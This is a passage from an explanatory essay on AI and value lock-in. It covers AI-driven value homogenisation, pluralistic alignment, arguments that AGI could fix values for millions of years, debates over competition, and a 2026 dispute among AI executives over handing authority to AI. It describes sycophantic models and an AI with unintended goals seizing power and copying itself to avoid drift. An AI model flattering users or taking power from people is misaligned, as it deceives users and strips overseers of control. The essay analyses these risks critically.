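Qiu and colleagues mention several forces that could weaken the loop, including human fact-checking and abilities that models gain without human data. Both help most with factual questions. A model can learn mathematics from problems whose answers a computer can check, but a computer can't check whether loyalty to family should outweigh fairness. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that people may explore more as they discover new uses for a chatbot, which could explain why variety sometimes rose.

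Research on recommendation algorithms, the closest precedent, gives reason for caution in predicting whether AI will make values more alike or harder to change. Some experiments found that these algorithms create echo chambers, others did not, and Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

### Models that represent many sets of values

One response is to keep the models varied. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel (2025) divided a fixed body of training data among different numbers of models and retrained them on their own output ten times. A varied set of models performed better in the long run than a single one, and the best number of models rose with each round. The experiment did not involve people, so it supports the case for variety only indirectly.

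Another response is to adapt the AI to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which shared AI can reduce the variety of people's writing to a very low level, while personalisation can preserve it. Qiu and colleagues argue, however, that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

Their own formula suggests that the small ones would be harder to create. If each person has a separate AI, N − 1 is 1, and trust of 0.11 each way gives a product of about 0.01 instead of 1.21. But a personal AI would probably give its only user's views much more weight. Dhingra describes how models can become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user believes. Personalisation could therefore keep people's views different while making each person less likely to reconsider them.

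A third approach, pluralistic alignment, aims to have a model represent many value systems. Dhingra explains that the usual training methods average people's preferences, which flattens the differences between them. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, had already argued that aligning an AI with one person is not enough, and that developers should draw on a range of perspectives. A model can do this by presenting several views in one answer. Dhingra notes that current models tend to give such answers, but that this reduces the variety between answers. If everyone gets the same balanced summary from a model, a view it leaves out may disappear from all of those conversations at once.

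Models can already argue from different values when someone asks them to. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had each of their ten models answer as a supporter of a value, as an opponent and with no assigned role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model supported the value most when answering as a supporter, least as an opponent, and somewhere in between with no role. People can therefore get most of the variety by asking for it, but it does little for those who never ask.

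Some values may also be harder to request than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested which methods could shift each of the ten values in two small open models. A prompt was enough to shift six values in one model and seven in the other. In both models, shifting tradition took further training, which an ordinary user cannot do.

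## How powerful AI systems could hold values fixed for a very long time

Even values that almost everyone shares can change, and wars, inventions and new generations have overturned many of them. Some longtermists think AGI could remove most of these sources of change, so that whoever held power at the time could fix a society's values for millions of years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the technical case for this view in *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022).

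### Two definitions of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as an event that narrows the range of values powerful actors might end up with. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The philosopher Toby Ord had used a different test in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, where something is locked in if it is almost impossible to change.

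The definitions can give different results. A world ruler might be able to free every slave tomorrow but almost certainly never do it. Slavery would then be locked in under the 2022 definition, because nobody with power is likely to end it, but not under a literal reading of Ord's test, because ending it would be easy. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill prefers the 2022 definition because he thinks cases like this are central. He accepts that it draws no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects. It also allows some change, so a regime could rewrite its laws every decade and still count as locked in, as long as its values stayed within the narrow range.

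### How AGI could make lock-in possible

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in would be feasible. They say much less about whether anyone would want it, so their paper is not a forecast.

They argue that an AGI could preserve values more reliably than texts or heirs can. A king who wants his values to outlive him can write them down or teach them to an heir, but texts are ambiguous and heirs have their own ideas. An AGI that understood the king's values could be stored as a file, which computers can copy exactly and repair by comparing the copies. Centuries later, someone could restart the original AGI and ask how the values apply to a case the king never imagined. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

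The systems that act on the values also have to stay faithful to them. They would need to keep learning, and learning can change their goals. If the changes are random, copies of a system can correct one another by majority vote. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of drifting in any year, independently of the others. An institution run by one copy would go wrong about once a century. With five copies that vote on every decision and replace any that have drifted at the end of the year, the institution would go wrong only if at least three drifted in the same year, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. With eleven copies, the probability is less than 1 in 2 billion.

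Voting doesn't help with an error that all the copies share. If developers trained the AGI on a subtly wrong version of the values, all eleven copies would vote for the same mistake. The copies might also change together, because an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest. The institution could guard against this by restarting the original, which has never heard the argument, and having it check its successors. But this check can't reveal a mistake that the original learned in training.

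The remaining threats are natural disasters, rebellions and rival powers, which come from outside the AGI. MacAskill imagines a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It has an AGI enforce the constitution and keeps copies of the AGI in many places. It also builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from building robots that don't. Without a dominant power, one country could do this within its own borders. Two countries could also have AGI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do.

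Finnveden and colleagues say without qualification that, given AGI, it will be possible to preserve detailed values without losing information. They think that, with enough investment, AGI-based institutions could pursue those values faithfully "with high probability". Their claim about outside threats has the most demanding condition, which is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They think it could then last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

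### What MacAskill adds

MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values last, including the ability to design new minds. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AIs, and their makers could choose their preferences. Parents might be able to do the same for their children. A dictator who designed the whole population to approve of the regime would not need to spy on anyone. Values could also become fixed in a democracy if each generation designed the next to share its moral views and nobody grew up inclined to question them.

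Very long lives would have a similar effect. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who live for a very long time could still change their minds, but MacAskill thinks they may also be able to edit their own beliefs, so a zealot, for example, could choose to be permanently certain of one religion.

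He also expects disruption to become rarer. A world with one dominant power would have no rivals to force change on it, and a dictator would never have to defend a moral view against critics. Society might eventually run out of major inventions to make, which would remove another source of disruption.

Even in a world with many powers, conquest could stop if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen with star systems. Whoever was strongest or richest when space settlement began might then keep their share indefinitely. Settlement could begin soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

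A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He gives no failure rates, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose each period carries a 5% risk that the regime falls. Twenty periods would last

10 × (2^20 − 1) ≈ 10.5 million years

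and the regime would survive all of them with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Now compare a regime with a steady 1% risk per century. It starts out much safer, but it would last only about 10,000 years on average, and its chance of reaching 10 million years is practically zero.

The first regime does better because its annual risk keeps falling. A 5% risk over the first 10 years is roughly 1 in 200 a year. The twentieth period lasts more than 5 million years, so a 5% risk over that period is only about 1 in 100 million a year. To get there, the regime has to keep halving its annual risk until it is about 500,000 times lower than at the start. If the risk stopped falling at any point, it would be steady from then on, like the other regime's.

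### Why history might stop changing

Clarke and Whittlestone warned that the effects of faster moral progress could fade over time. Many people raise the same objection to any attempt to shape the far future, other than preventing extinction. Almost nothing people did in the past has had a predictable effect over very long periods, so they ask why the coming century should be different.

MacAskill replies that a long period of change can still end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that this is possible. His better argument is that past rulers failed to fix their values for specific reasons: they died, they couldn't choose their successors' values, and unexpected events or foreign powers upset their plans. Technology could remove each of these obstacles. It would probably have to remove nearly all of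 them to make values last, since a regime whose rulers never died could still lose a war.

He also questions the special status of extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect which civilisation exists here, so the case for preventing it depends partly on how good the alternatives would be. Someone who is willing to compare human and alien civilisations in this way has little reason not to compare two human ones.

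MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than extinction or AI taking control from people.

### Whether competition would keep changing values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software changes too. Immortality doesn't stop competition either, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. Hanson thinks lock-in by takeover would require one AI to become far more capable than everyone else very quickly, and he doubts that this will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

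*AGI and Lock-in*, published about two months later, partly answers the point about stability. Firms change as their members and circumstances change, and people rewrite software, but an archived copy of a program stays the same. An institution that kept checking itself against an archived AGI would be unlike any firm or city so far.

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers competition the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument, made in a series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his reasoning.

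Karnofsky nevertheless gives three ways competition could end. The first developer of AI that automates science might gain a lead over everyone else equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack each other. Or space settlements might be easy to defend. MacAskill makes similar arguments and adds that even a small lead could become decisive if AI progress kept accelerating.

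Even if competition continued, the result might be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings could end up populating most of the galaxy, which is a form of value erosion. Hanson agrees that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster if people empower central organisations to regulate competition.

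Karnofsky thinks most of his wider argument holds even without lock-in, because this could still be humanity's last chance to shape the move to a world run by something very different. He also points out that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, while a few years under leaders who want it might be enough to make it permanent.

### If alignment fails, or moral views converge

Fixing chosen values in an AGI requires reliable alignment, which nobody has achieved for systems far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, as Fortune (2026) reported. Until alignment is reliable, a ruler who used an AGI to preserve a constitution might lock in values different from the ones it contains.

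Lock-in could still happen without anyone intending it. An AI that took power with unintended goals could copy itself and check its copies for drift, just as an AGI serving a dictator could. Its values might be less stable, though, if it couldn't reliably pass them on to more capable successors.

A more hopeful objection is that people who reflect carefully will eventually reach the same moral conclusions, so it matters much less who holds power first. This holds only if moral reasoning leads people with different starting points to the same answers, and if powerful people actually reflect and act on their conclusions. MacAskill doubts that a dictator would reflect much, since nobody could make him face an opposing argument. Someone who had edited away all doubt would have no reason to reflect. *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay from Forethought, argues against expecting widespread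 convergence and considers whether people with different values could get a good future through trade instead.

### Keeping values open to revision

Even some people who fear lock-in see the appeal of some stability. Karnofsky finds lock-in scary by default but says that locking in protections for human rights could be good. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock anything in can look reckless, because a fascist regime might later take over.

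The US Constitution, as written in 1787, required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. An AGI that enforced the founders' wishes exactly would have enforced this requirement, unless it also respected the procedure they created for amending the document. An amendment procedure lets later generations correct such mistakes, but it also lets them remove rights.

MacAskill argues, in a book passage quoted by Hanson, that preventing a more thorough lock-in requires locking in some institutions and ideas. He calls this "the lock-in paradox". His ideal is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. In the meantime he favours political experiments, cultural diversity and certain forms of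 free speech. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

Hanson supports more experimentation but objects to the rest. An authority strong enough to stop nations from competing, or to make the world wait for centuries, might itself fix values. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. His criticism applies most strongly to the population rules and the long reflection, and much less to free speech, which doesn't need a world authority.

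A gradual approach might need less central power. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones, a hopeful counterpart to lock-in escape velocity. For instance, governments might agree not to settle space for 10 years and use that time to negotiate a better agreement. Each agreement would expire unless they renewed it, so a mistake would be easier to undo. But a single powerful state could refuse to renew.

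### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and say that insisting on human control becomes irrational once AI is demonstrably safer.

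Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

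Executives at rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." OpenAI's Dean Ball has called the expectation that AI will take over a "silent consensus" in the industry. In a Harvard lecture, he said people share this expectation because they think a takeover is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

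Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure, Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

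In their public statements, both sides reject government by AI. Amodei's distinction is clear for driving but less clear for the economy his essay describes, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Lock-in depends mostly on whether people could take back a decision they had handed to AI. Passengers can return to driving themselves, at least while they remember how, but citizens might have no way to reclaim authority from an AI that ran the police and the army.

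On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such limits could make it less likely that an AI takes power for itself. They would do less to stop a government from using obedient AI to stay in office, because some people, though not most, would still be in control.
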